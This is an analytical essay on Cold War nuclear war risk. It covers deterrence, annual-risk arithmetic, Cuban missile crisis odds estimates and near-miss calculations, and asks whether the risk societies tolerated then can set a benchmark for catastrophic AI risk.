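# Cold War nuclear war risk as evidence of what societies will tolerate

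## Nuclear deterrence and the argument from tolerated risk

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It was at the centre of American and Soviet security policy for most of the Cold War. Both governments kept thousands of nuclear weapons, many of them ready for use at short notice, while some of their own leaders and analysts put the chance of nuclear war at around 1% a year, or far higher in a crisis. People still worked, raised families and paid the taxes that funded the weapons.

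If whole societies lived for decades with a danger of this order, their conduct may show how much catastrophic risk people will tolerate. It may perhaps also suggest what limit to set on the risk from artificial intelligence (AI), which some specialists also regard as a possible source of catastrophe. Judging this argument requires some knowledge of how deterrence works, a little arithmetic, and clarity about what "tolerate" means.

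### How deterrence works, and how it can fail

Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, stated the American doctrine most plainly in public in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) in San Francisco. Its central idea was an "assured-destruction capability", the ability to absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. McNamara listed the forces that provided it, including 1,000 land-based missile launchers, 41 missile submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. If 400 of those had been delivered on the Soviet Union, they would have destroyed over a third of its population and half of its industry, so attacking the United States would have been suicidal.

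James Scouras's *Framing the Questions*, a survey of what analysts know about nuclear risk, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union each spread their weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, so that neither could hope to destroy all of the other's forces in a single attack. Strategists call the resulting condition mutual vulnerability. Each side could destroy the other's population, and this was supposed to keep both safe, since neither government could gain by striking first.

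The condition was hard to escape. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara advised against one proposed deployment of anti-missile defences, arguing that the Soviet Union would have to respond with more offensive weapons, leaving the United States no better protected. International relations theorists call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response.

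A policy of this kind lowers the chance of deliberate attack, but it can't bring the chance of war to zero, partly because of what governments do to make the threat believable. Once deterrence has failed, retaliation protects nobody and may bring further destruction on the country that retaliates. Thomas Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that such a threat can still work if the adversary believes it, however much carrying it out would hurt whoever made it. To be believed, governments keep forces on alert and arrange for retaliation to go ahead even if an attack kills the national leadership.

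Those arrangements could lead to a war that nobody chose. If only the president could physically launch the weapons, an enemy might disarm the country by striking Washington, but letting commanders further down launch them puts more people in a position to start a war. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman's chapter on estimating the chance of nuclear war, treats this as an unsolved dilemma. Speed creates a similar problem. Several countries are prepared to launch on warning, before any enemy warhead has landed. Max Roser points out in Our World in Data's *Nuclear weapons* (2022) that under such a policy, a false alarm can leave leaders only minutes to decide whether to retaliate against an attack that isn't happening.

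Officials knew that deterrence could fail. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a synopsis of McNamara's views, calls for forces able to limit the damage "should deterrence fail, by accident or miscalculation". McNamara used much the same language to President Johnson in another draft memorandum. But planners prepared mostly for a massive surprise attack. Based on evidence that has since come to light, Scouras thinks that accidents, misunderstandings and false alarms were arguably likelier to lead to nuclear use than deliberate calculation.

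*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019) asks whether we are sure that we want to reduce the risk. Deterrence depends on the fear that any use of a nuclear weapon might escalate into a general catastrophe. Smaller arsenals would make the worst possible war less destructive, which might make some war more likely. If so, deterrence requires some chance of disaster, which better engineering could reduce but not eliminate.

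A deterrence failure is a war in which nuclear weapons are used despite the threat of retaliation. The term covers anything from a single detonation to a full-scale exchange of thousands of warheads, and much confusion in the literature comes from failing to distinguish them. Hellman uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably for simplicity, while Scouras counts even one detonation outside a test as nuclear war, because any use could draw in the major powers. Estimates of the risk of full-scale war and estimates of the risk of any nuclear use are therefore not interchangeable.

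### How a yearly risk adds up

"The probability of nuclear war" means nothing until someone names a period of time, as Hellman insists. The usual unit is the annual probability, the chance that the event happens within a given year. To turn it into a figure for a longer period, start with the chance of escape. If the chance of war in any year is p, supposing none has broken out before, then the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years in a row is that number multiplied by itself n times, (1 − p)^n. What remains is the chance of at least one war:

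1 − (1 − p)^n

A 1% annual risk of nuclear war over the 45 or so years of the Cold War gives a cumulative risk of 1 − 0.99^45, or about 36%. At 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk is about 4%. Adding the annual risks would give 45% in the first case, which is too high because it counts risk in years after a war has already happened.

| Annual probability | Over 45 years | Over 85 years |
|---|---|---|
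| 0.1% | 4% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 35% |
| 1% | 36% | 57% |
| 2% | 60% | 82% |

The second period, which Hellman uses, is the life expectancy of a child born today. At a risk of 1% a year, that child would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war in their lifetime. In *Rethinking National Security*, Hellman finds that even a risk of 1 in 500 a year adds up to nearly 1 in 6 over an 80-year life, the odds in Russian roulette. In *Atomic Horizons*, Open Nuclear Network calculates that reducing the risk to 0.04% a year would lower the chance of nuclear weapons use by 2100 to 1 in 33.

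The formula assumes the same risk every year, but nobody believes the risk was constant during the Cold War. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the October 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in the 66 years after 1955. When the risk varies, the chance of avoiding war over the whole period is the product of the chances for each year, so quite different histories can produce the same total. If 44 of the 45 years each carried a risk of 0.1% and the other year carried a risk of one in three, the total would again be about 36%. One in three is the lower end of the range President Kennedy later gave for the odds of war in the Cuban crisis. An average of 1% a year may therefore describe a steady background danger or a fairly safe policy interrupted by one very dangerous year, and people might reasonably feel differently about living under the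 two.

It also matters whether people expect the danger to last. Scouras notes that even a very low annual likelihood of catastrophe leads to near certainty over enough years, so long as it doesn't decrease. If it does decrease, the total risk can stay well below certainty. For example, a risk that starts at 1% a year and halves every decade comes to about 18% over all future time. Someone who tolerated the danger of 1962 in the hope that it would pass had not thereby agreed to live with the same danger forever.

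### Tolerated and accepted risk

In ordinary speech, people tolerate a risk when they live with it, whether or not they approve of it, and accept a risk when they knowingly agree to bear it for the sake of something they want. The two are easily confused, and British safety regulators once had to explain the difference. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. The Health and Safety Executive responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), which covers civil reactors, not weapons.

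The Health and Safety Executive wrote, "'Tolerability' does not mean 'acceptability'." By its definition, people tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it to secure certain benefits, are confident that somebody is controlling it properly, and continue to reduce it where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". This use of "tolerate" is stricter than the everyday one because it requires a benefit and trust in the controls. The Cold War public plainly tolerated the risk of nuclear war in the everyday sense. It is uncertain whether the public tolerated it in the Executive's sense, and more uncertain whether the public accepted it.

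Even outright approval of deterrence can be hard to interpret. Hellman, who considers the present risk of nuclear war unacceptably high, reports that others see that risk as "both acceptable and necessary" because they fear that the proposed reforms would increase it. They judge deterrence to be safer than the alternatives, but they might not accept a risk of that size if a safer option were available.

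Economists call a preference inferred from what people do, instead of what they say, a revealed preference, and a later literature applies the idea to technological hazards. For example, a Health and Safety Executive document puts the risk of death from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at about 1 in 100 a year. If a climber knows this and climbs anyway, one can infer that the climber finds the climbing worth the danger. But the inference depends on the climber knowing the odds, being free to stay at home, and getting the pleasure as well as the risk. It does not justify imposing a 1-in-100 risk on the climber's neighbour. The same document reports that people want involuntary risks, which come from other people's activities, reduced "to very low levels indeed" compared with the risks they choose.

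### The benchmark argument

With these distinctions, the inference from the Cold War to AI can be stated precisely enough to test. The version below, the benchmark argument, is a reconstruction and does not come from any one author.

1. The risk of nuclear war was large.
2. The people who bore it knew that it was.
3. They could have refused it.
4. The case of AI is alike in the respects that matter.

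The conclusion is that a risk of similar size from AI is tolerable too.

The conclusion that such a risk is "tolerable" can be read as a forecast or as guidance for regulators. As a forecast, it means that societies will probably put up with the risk. The second and third premises hardly matter to this reading, because people can live for a long time with a danger they underestimate or can't escape. As guidance, it means that a legal or technical limit could properly be set at that level, and then it becomes essential that people know about the risk and are free to refuse it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper on safety limits for AI, similarly distinguishes risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society will withstand, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. The Cold War is direct evidence only of risk tolerance.

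The comparison with nuclear war can also support an argument for caution. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duty to regulate AI, notes that people take the prospect of nuclear war seriously even though they assume its probability is not extremely high. Because many AI experts now rate the danger from AI as comparable, the paper concludes that AI "clearly requires caution". It draws the same likeness between the two dangers as the benchmark argument, but it treats nuclear war as a danger that governments worked to reduce and not as evidence of a level of danger they were content with.

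In the first premise, "large" has to cover both how likely nuclear war was and how bad it would have been. Scouras warns against multiplying the two into a single number, because that would hide the difference between an unlikely catastrophe and a frequent smaller harm. Analysts also disagree about the worst case. Scouras thinks nuclear war could kill billions but sees no credible scenario in which it causes human extinction, while Roser thinks it is unclear whether humanity could survive a full-scale war. If Scouras is right, tolerating a 1% chance of nuclear war is not a precedent for tolerating a 1% chance of extinction from AI or any other cause.

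The astronomer Martin Rees, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012), gives reason to doubt both the second and third premises. Rees joined student demonstrations during the Cuban crisis and recalls being anxious, but says the protesters would have been "paralytically scared" had they realised how close war was. He says Europeans were "dragooned" into a gamble, and wonders what odds they would have accepted if asked for their informed consent. He himself would not have accepted a one-in-six chance of nuclear disaster, even if the alternative were a certain Soviet invasion of Western Europe. This is one person's judgment, made fifty years later, and many people at the time may have disagreed. Voters in the NATO democracies could at least vote out a government over its nuclear policy. Soviet citizens had no such power, nor did people in countries outside both alliances, who would also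 have suffered the effects of a large war.

McNamara went further and denied that anyone could refuse the risk. He told his audience in 1967 that every future age would be an atomic age, and that "our freedom in this question consists only in facing the matter rationally". If he was right, the public's acquiescence is very weak evidence of its preferences. But if governments could have chosen safer policies without unbearable sacrifices, the decision to continue is some evidence of what risks were acceptable, though mainly to the governments.

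His remark also bears on the fourth premise. A Cold War government that gave up its arsenal would have faced an armed adversary. In 2026, people still disagreed about whether a company or state that declines to build advanced AI is in a comparable position. The benefits also differ, since deterrence offered protection from attack, while people hope AI will provide things they have never had. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* stresses that nuclear weapons are hard to make and outsiders can monitor their production, whereas AI is code and may be impossible to contain.

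These premises call for different kinds of evidence. Evidence about the size of the risk comes from the judgments of leaders who managed crises, calculations based on near misses, and estimates by officials and specialists. The dates when those judgments became public help establish who knew about the risk. Opinion polls show what citizens believed, and the record of protest movements and arms control shows how far they could change policy. The states that considered building the bomb and decided against it are the best test of whether refusal was possible. The numerical limits that officials set for nuclear accidents show how much risk governments thought proper when they stated a figure in advance. Whether anyone may impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it is a moral question. How closely the nuclear case resembles AI depends on what unit of harm the two share and how far rivalry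 actually forces the choice.

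## Leaders' judgments of the odds during the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American surveillance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach Washington within minutes of launch. President Kennedy had publicly warned a month earlier that he would not tolerate "offensive" weapons there. He announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and on 28 October the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Several of the Americans who managed the crisis later estimated how close it had come to war, and their answers range from no real risk to even odds.

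### What Kennedy and his advisers said

The best-known figure comes from *Kennedy*, a 1965 biography by Theodore Sorensen, the president's special counsel and speechwriter. As Scouras quotes it, Kennedy "later said" that the odds of the Soviets going "all the way to war" had seemed to him at the time to be "somewhere between one out of three and even". The figure is Kennedy's recollection after the crisis, and Sorensen, who gives no date for the remark, is the only source for it.

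Kennedy spoke of war without specifying nuclear war, but Scouras thinks this makes little difference, because a conventional war begun by the Soviets, perhaps in Berlin, would very likely have turned nuclear. Kennedy seems to have thought the same. Coleman (2007), in *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*, transcribes a secret White House recording from 29 October in which Kennedy tells his military chiefs that in an extreme situation "everybody would use nuclear weapons", and that even the small ones carry a grave risk of things getting out of control. A full-scale war would have been extremely lopsided. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, the United States could have launched about 3,000 weapons in a first salvo and the Soviet Union about 250.

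Later writers have often cited the figure carelessly. Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, writes that Kennedy put the odds of *nuclear* war at one in three, omitting the upper half of the range. Harvard Gazette's *JFK and the Cuban missile crisis* (2007) attributes the same range to "historians", which makes one man's recollection look like a scholarly consensus.

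Sorensen was close to the events, but he also looked after Kennedy's reputation. Blanton reports that Sorensen admitted to cutting references to a secret deal with the Soviets when he edited *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis. This doesn't prove that he embellished the odds. A high figure makes the escape more impressive, but it also suggests that the president gambled with everyone's lives, so it is hard to say whether a loyal aide would have overstated or understated it.

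McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, gave a far lower estimate in *Danger and Survival* (1988), putting the risk of nuclear war at up to 1 in 100. In an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*, he said the risk was greater than at any time before or since but still fairly small, because Kennedy and Khrushchev were both painfully aware of what a nuclear exchange would do. He also doubted that a limited use of nuclear weapons would lead both sides to turn to their full-scale war plans. A Moscow conference on the crisis did not fundamentally change his mind. But Blanton quotes him as saying that such a risk can be very small "and still much too large for comfort".

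Kennedy was talking about war and the other man about nuclear war, so both could have been right only if no more than about 3% of the wars Kennedy feared would have turned nuclear. That is hard to reconcile with what Kennedy told his chiefs on 29 October, so the two men disagreed about the odds.

Other participants' judgments fall between these or outside them. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) quotes Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon, who said "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange", and McNamara, who feared he might never see another Saturday night. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense who favoured harsher action against Cuba, apparently put the odds at one in ten. That figure is second-hand. It comes from a passage by the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, which Milan reproduces in *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*.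 Nobody seems to have recorded comparable odds from Khrushchev or his colleagues, so these judgments all come from the American side.

These men had attended many of the same meetings and read much of the same intelligence, yet their estimates differ by a factor of up to 50. Hellman warns that participants sometimes had reasons to play the danger down and sometimes to play it up. McNamara, for example, had a reason to play it up, because he came to believe that nations would eventually be destroyed if fallible humans kept nuclear weapons, and the crisis was his best illustration. Scouras observes that intuitive estimates of nuclear risk tend to cluster at either 1% or 50%. Bundy's figure was 1%, and the top of Kennedy's range was 50%. Bundy and Kennedy may have meant little more than "unlikely, but frightening" and "it could have gone either way".

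### What Washington did not know

Kennedy died in 1963 and Bundy in 1996, before one of the most alarming episodes of the crisis became widely known. A 2002 Russian book by Aleksandr Mozgovoi described a dispute aboard a Soviet submarine. In Scouras's summary, American ships were dropping depth charges to force the submarine to surface when its captain, Valentin Savitsky, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare to launch a nuclear-armed torpedo at them. Soviet procedures required three top officers to consent. Another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to surface and wait for orders from Moscow.

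The story depends on what crew members remembered decades later, and Hellman presents it as an allegation. Accounts also differ, with Ellsberg saying that one man overruled two others and Scouras that one officer persuaded the captain to change his mind. An order to prepare a torpedo is some way short of a launch, and the rule about three officers may have worked as its designers intended. But the encounter was dangerous even without the quarrel. Hellman writes that American destroyers attacked three Soviet submarines that each carried a nuclear torpedo, and that no American knew about the torpedoes.

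The battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba are a less clear-cut case of ignorance. They caused a sensation in January 1992, when General Anatoli Gribkov, who had helped coordinate the Soviet deployment, described them at a conference in Havana. Besides the warheads for the longer-range missiles, Coleman counts 12 nuclear warheads for Lunas (short-range rockets for use against troops), 80 for cruise missiles, six bombs and four mines. Gribkov also seemed to say that the Soviet commander on the island, General Issa Pliev, had authority to use these weapons against an American invasion. When McNamara learned of the warheads, he said that the world had come "within a hair breadth of nuclear war". *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras, 2019) opens with his remark.

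Historians soon corrected the claim that Soviet commanders in Cuba could use nuclear weapons on their own authority. Moscow had forbidden them to do so without explicit orders, Coleman explains, and the document that would have given Pliev permission lay unsigned in a Moscow vault. The Luna warheads were apparently more than 450 kilometres from their launchers. Sorensen still repeated the claim at a John F. Kennedy Library (2002) forum, and the Harvard Gazette did so five years later. In Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that nothing learned since justifies lowering Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war, partly because the local commander could have fired the weapons without further codes or commands from Moscow. Pliev was physically able to do this, and Coleman grants that he might have been tempted if he was about to lose the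 weapons, but he did not have permission.

Coleman also shows that American officials knew more during the crisis than they later remembered. On 25 October a low-flying aircraft photographed a Luna launcher, and Kennedy heard about it the next day. Lunas were too inaccurate to be much use with conventional explosives. Intelligence officials could not prove that nuclear warheads had arrived, so they advised policymakers to assume that they had. Admiral Robert Dennison, who would have commanded an invasion, asked for tactical nuclear weapons in case his troops encountered Soviet nuclear weapons.

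McNamara later said at the Kennedy Library that "we never in the world believed" Khrushchev had tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. Minutes later he recalled Dennison's request and the reply that the admiral was "crazy as Hell". Coleman reports that in February 1963 McNamara had told journalists he believed nuclear warheads had moved into Cuba, though he did not say which kind. If a central participant can misremember what he knew, anyone's memory of how probable war had felt may be unreliable too.

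It is unclear whether these discoveries would have raised or lowered Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates. Bundy took part in discussions of the Lunas in November 1962, so he had at least considered that danger when he wrote "up to 1 in 100" in 1988. American analysts had never recognised that some of the cruise missiles were nuclear, but Scouras says Kennedy and Bundy may have made some general allowance for such surprises.

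The new evidence undermines Bundy's reasoning more than his estimate. He trusted in the two leaders' caution, but that helps only if their subordinates follow orders. According to McNamara, Khrushchev had specifically ordered Pliev not to fire on American U-2 reconnaissance planes, and a Soviet missile shot one down anyway. In PBS's *Doomsday Machine author Daniel Ellsberg says Americans have escaped self-annihilation by luck*, Ellsberg says he thinks both leaders were bluffing and meant to back off if necessary, "and yet events got away from them". McNamara takes a similar view in the documentary *The Fog of War*, which Planetarian Perspectives' *A Planetarian Hero Passes* quotes. He says that Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro were all rational, and that luck prevented nuclear war.

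Both leaders retreated within about a day when they began to lose control of events, which supports Bundy's view. Ellsberg still puts the risk on the worst day above one in ten, and Hellman estimates that a crisis like this one has a greater than 10% chance of ending in full-scale nuclear war. Bundy's ceiling looks too low, but Toton and Scouras point out that nobody has assessed how likely two of the incidents were to lead to escalation. Without such assessments, there is no good way to choose between one in ten and one in three.

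### The odds as an annual risk

Spreading the risk of the crisis over the whole Cold War makes these judgments comparable with the annual probabilities that analysts usually quote. The Cold War lasted 38 years if counted from 1953, by which time both powers had tested hydrogen bombs, to the Soviet collapse in 1991. If the chance of war in the crisis was P, the constant annual probability that gives the same total risk is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/38).

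| Source of the estimate | Odds in the crisis | Equivalent annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bundy | up to 1 in 100 | up to 0.03% |
| Nitze, as Ellsberg reports it | 1 in 10 | 0.3% |
| Kennedy, lower figure | 1 in 3 | 1.1% |
| Kennedy, upper figure | even | 1.8% |

Kennedy's lower figure works out to almost exactly the familiar 1% a year. That is partly a coincidence of the period chosen, since his range becomes 0.9% to 1.5% over the 45 years used earlier. It also depends on treating his "war" as nuclear war. If only half of such wars had turned nuclear, the range over 38 years would fall to between 0.5% and 0.8%. But the calculation also assumes zero risk for the rest of the Cold War, which is certainly too low. The match with other estimates of about 1% is not independent confirmation, because Hellman's figure relies heavily on the Cuban crisis.

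Bundy's estimate is at least 40 times lower than Kennedy's. Anyone who cites leaders' judgments to argue that Americans lived with a 1% annual risk has to explain why they rely on Kennedy's remark rather than the book by Bundy, his national security adviser.

Averaging also hides how concentrated the danger was. Odds of one in three amount to about 3% a day over the 13 days from when Kennedy first saw the photographs to when Khrushchev backed down. At a steady risk of 1% a year, it would take three years to accumulate as much risk as in one of those days.

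### What Kennedy's choices reveal

If Kennedy really thought war was that likely, his decisions might show how much risk he was prepared to run. At first he leaned towards an air strike, as did almost everyone he consulted. At the Kennedy Library, McNamara described the meeting that settled the question. General Walter Sweeney, who would have led the attack, had planned 1,080 sorties for the first day, with an invasion to follow. Kennedy asked those present for their views, and the majority favoured attacking. He then asked Sweeney whether he was confident of destroying every missile and warhead. Sweeney said he was not, and Kennedy chose the blockade.

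Kennedy thought the blockade was risky. In his televised address, excerpted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Cuban Missile Crisis Legacies and Lessons* (1982), he warned that "no one can foresee precisely what course it will take" or what casualties it might bring. On 27 October, with the missiles nearly operational and a U-2 pilot dead, the Joint Chiefs unanimously recommended attacking within about 30 hours, and McNamara recalled that most of the civilian advisers agreed. Kennedy put off retaliating for the lost plane, although he had earlier agreed to retaliate.

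President Kennedy sent his brother Robert to promise the Soviet ambassador that the United States would not invade Cuba and to assure him that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey. The administration denied for years that this was a trade. Blanton relates that Robert Kennedy made the deal explicit but handed back the Soviet letter recording it, saying it could irreparably harm his political career. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that the president had been willing to propose a public trade through the United Nations if the crisis had dragged on.

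Kennedy acted like someone who was uncomfortable with a one-in-three chance of war. Given a choice between attacking and waiting, he waited, and he agreed to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey to end the danger. He gave up fairly little, since those involved regarded the missiles as obsolete, but he evidently thought that admitting to the concession would be damaging.

Kennedy did not take the safest course, however. He could have left the missiles in place or offered the trade at the start. *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a critical chapter on Kennedy's record, argues that going to the brink was irresponsible and unnecessary. McNamara said in 2002 that the missiles in Cuba had not changed the deterrent relationship, since each side could already deter the other, which lends the argument some support. If so, Kennedy ran a grave risk largely for the sake of credibility. He gave that reason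 in his address, calling the deployment unacceptable "if our courage and our commitments are ever to be trusted again".

But these odds don't show how much risk Kennedy found acceptable. Sorensen doesn't say whether they applied to the blockade, to an air strike or to the crisis as a whole. We also don't know how dangerous Kennedy thought the alternatives were. He suspected that Khrushchev might use the missiles to gain the upper hand over Berlin. If he believed that doing nothing would lead to a worse confrontation there, running the risk in October may have seemed safer.

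Kennedy had not deliberately accepted these odds in advance, either. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, Bundy later wrote that nobody had thought it necessary in September to consider what to do if the Soviets disregarded the president's warnings. He called this "a failure of foresight". Kennedy had publicly committed himself to act against missiles that his intelligence agencies did not expect, and he recognized the risk of that commitment only when the missiles were discovered.

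### The weapons Kennedy left in Cuba

The months after 28 October offer better evidence of a risk that Kennedy knowingly accepted. Thousands of Soviet troops were still in Cuba, along with the Lunas and hundreds of other short-range missiles. In Coleman's account, the administration first drew up a long list of weapons that the Soviets had to remove, then shortened it when Khrushchev objected. On 7 November Nitze asked whether the Lunas belonged on the list. McNamara said that they were not offensive weapons "in the way in which we meant the term", and Bundy feared that adding them would look like further pressure. The advisers decided to insist that the Soviets remove their bombers, but not the other items.

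On 29 November Kennedy said he expected the Soviets to withdraw their troops and the Lunas only in return for a formal American guarantee not to invade Cuba. He did not want to be bound by one, and said that "we would much rather have all this stuff there". The Joint Chiefs disagreed because they worried about the American naval base at Guantánamo and the troops who might one day have to invade. They asked for more low-level flights to find out whether the Lunas had left. Kennedy refused because he would have no good response if the Soviets or Cubans shot down another plane.

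This fits the definition of an accepted risk because Kennedy knew about the launchers, had been advised to assume that warheads were present, considered what it would take to get rid of them and decided against it. The danger was also real, since the tactical warheads stayed in Cuba until December, although Khrushchev had assured Kennedy on 20 November that all nuclear weapons were gone. The Soviets had apparently planned at first to give the Lunas to the Cubans. Khrushchev decided to bring all the warheads home because Castro's behaviour had alarmed him, not because Washington had insisted.

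Even so, this risk differed in kind from the one Kennedy described to Sorensen. The Lunas could not reach the United States and mattered chiefly if American troops landed in Cuba, which was Kennedy's decision. Nobody put a probability on the risk they posed. Kennedy's willingness to live with some short-range rockets under those conditions is very weak evidence of how he would have viewed a permanent one-in-three, or even one-in-a-hundred, chance of general war.

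The public could have known about this smaller risk. On 20 November 1962 the *New York Herald Tribune* reported on its front page that Cuba had Luna rockets and probably nuclear warheads for them. In February 1963 McNamara confirmed on national television that the rockets could almost certainly carry nuclear warheads. Kennedy's critics in Congress were more interested in rumours of long-range missiles hidden in caves, and by the summer most of them had turned to other issues.

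The American public had little say in the risks taken in October 1962. Kennedy kept the discovery of the missiles from Congress, the press and the public until he had settled on a response, and his estimate of the odds did not appear in print until 1965. Cubans had even less say. Castro had recommended using the nuclear weapons despite the consequences for Cuba. When McNamara asked him in 1992 what those would have been, he replied that the country would have disappeared.

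## Calculations from near misses and years without war

The Americans who managed the Cuban crisis disagreed by a factor of up to 50 about the odds that it would lead to nuclear war. A few analysts have tried to replace such judgments with calculation. Their evidence is the years that have passed without a nuclear war and the occasions when one might have begun.

### What a clean record proves

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a poor guide to the risk under deterrence. Only the United States then had the bomb, so it could attack without fear of nuclear retaliation, as Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) point out in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*. Japan's leaders did not know the weapon existed, so the threat of it could not have made them surrender, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting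 Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, which makes 71 years without a nuclear war through the end of 2025.

A run of 71 years without nuclear war rules out some high estimates of the annual risk. If that risk is a constant p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^71.

| Annual probability of nuclear war | Chance of 71 years without one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,800 |
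| 4% | 6% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

Statisticians commonly reject any value that would have given the observed record less than a 5% chance of happening. For 71 years without nuclear war, this puts the 95% upper bound on the annual risk at about 4%. The record sets no lower bound, since a risk of zero would also produce it. At 1% a year, the world had about an even chance of avoiding war for that long, and at 0.01% it was almost certain to. Someone who initially thought those two risks equally plausible should now give the higher one a probability of about one in three, so the record is only weak evidence against it. It would take about 300 years without war to lower the upper bound to 1%, and about 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%.

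Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate from the same record. It adds one to the number of wars and two to the number of years, then divides the first by the second, giving 1/73, or about 1.4% a year. This is only limited support for the familiar 1%, because much of the estimate comes from the rule's starting assumption, which uses no information about nuclear weapons. The rule treats every annual probability between 0 and 100% as equally plausible before considering the record. Another standard starting assumption, which also uses no such information, puts more weight on very low and very high values and gives 0.7%.

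People living through the Cold War had even less evidence. At the end of 1962, after eight years without war, the upper bound on the risk was 31% a year, and it was still 8% when the Soviet Union collapsed. The absence of war would also be compatible with a 50% chance of war in October 1962, if the other years were fairly safe.

### Survivorship bias

Only people who have escaped a disaster are left to judge how likely it was, which creates survivorship bias. In the extreme case, where a nuclear war would kill everyone, anyone able to look back would see a history without one, whether the risk had been tiny or enormous, so nobody could use that history to estimate the risk. Baum and colleagues cite work by Milan Ćirković and others on this effect and conclude that the true risk is probably higher than the historical frequency suggests.

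Other analysts use the record without this correction. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, rejects a risk of 10% a year because it would have left less than a 1 in 500 chance of 60 years without nuclear war. He adds in a footnote that this reasoning may need to be reconsidered if McNamara was right that the world has simply been lucky.

The size of the bias depends on how likely it is that someone would have survived a nuclear war and been able to do this calculation. If the chance is one in two, the upper bound rises from 4% a year to 5%. If it is one in ten, the bound rises to 7%, and if it is one in a hundred, to 10%. If Scouras is right that nuclear war would not cause extinction, a war would probably have left historians somewhere, and the record keeps most of its modest value as evidence. The correction is large only for people who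 think a war would have ended civilisation nearly everywhere.

A more basic objection is that no correction is needed. If dangerous worlds tend to destroy the people in them, being alive is some evidence of living in a safer one. On this view, that evidence cancels the selection effect, and the simple calculation stands. Philosophers who study selection effects disagree about whether one's own existence can count as evidence in this way. For nuclear war, the choice between these views changes the upper bound on the risk by a few percentage points, but it doesn't help distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

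### Hellman's chain

Near misses contain information that a count of peaceful years leaves out. Hellman compares each year to a toss of a coin that has so far always landed tails. If the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, an observer has reason to think heads was a real possibility.

His example from engineering is the Concorde airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when one crash made it statistically the most dangerous airliner in the world. Debris burst a tyre, the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. Concorde tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Anyone who had studied these failures could have seen the danger before the first fatal crash. Engineers call this approach probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the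 chance of a disaster by multiplying the chances of the steps that lead to it.

In 2008 Hellman applied the method to nuclear deterrence. He was working alone, so he considered only crises over Cuba. He explains the calculation for students in Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

| Step | Chance of the step | Resulting annual probability |
|---|---|---|
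| An event occurs that could start a crisis over Cuba | 3 events in 50 years | 6% |
| The event leads to a major crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | 10% to 50% | 0.2% to 1% |
| Nuclear use grows into full-scale war | 10% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.5% |

The three events were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the later American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the first led to a major crisis, which is why the estimate is one in three. The figure of 0.2% to 1% covers any use of a nuclear weapon. The range for full-scale war is lower, and Hellman says he chose cautious numbers for that last step to avoid seeming alarmist.

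The first two steps contain less evidence than they appear to, because the number of potential triggers cancels out. Three events in 50 years, multiplied by one crisis in three events, is one crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. Hellman would have reached the same result if he had found six potential triggers, or only one. Baum and colleagues argue that he should have used ranges for these steps too, since the count could easily have come out differently. But only the number of crises affects the result, and one crisis in 50 years is statistically compatible with any underlying rate from about 0.05% to 11% a year. Hellman has since merged the two steps into a single estimate of how often major crises occur.

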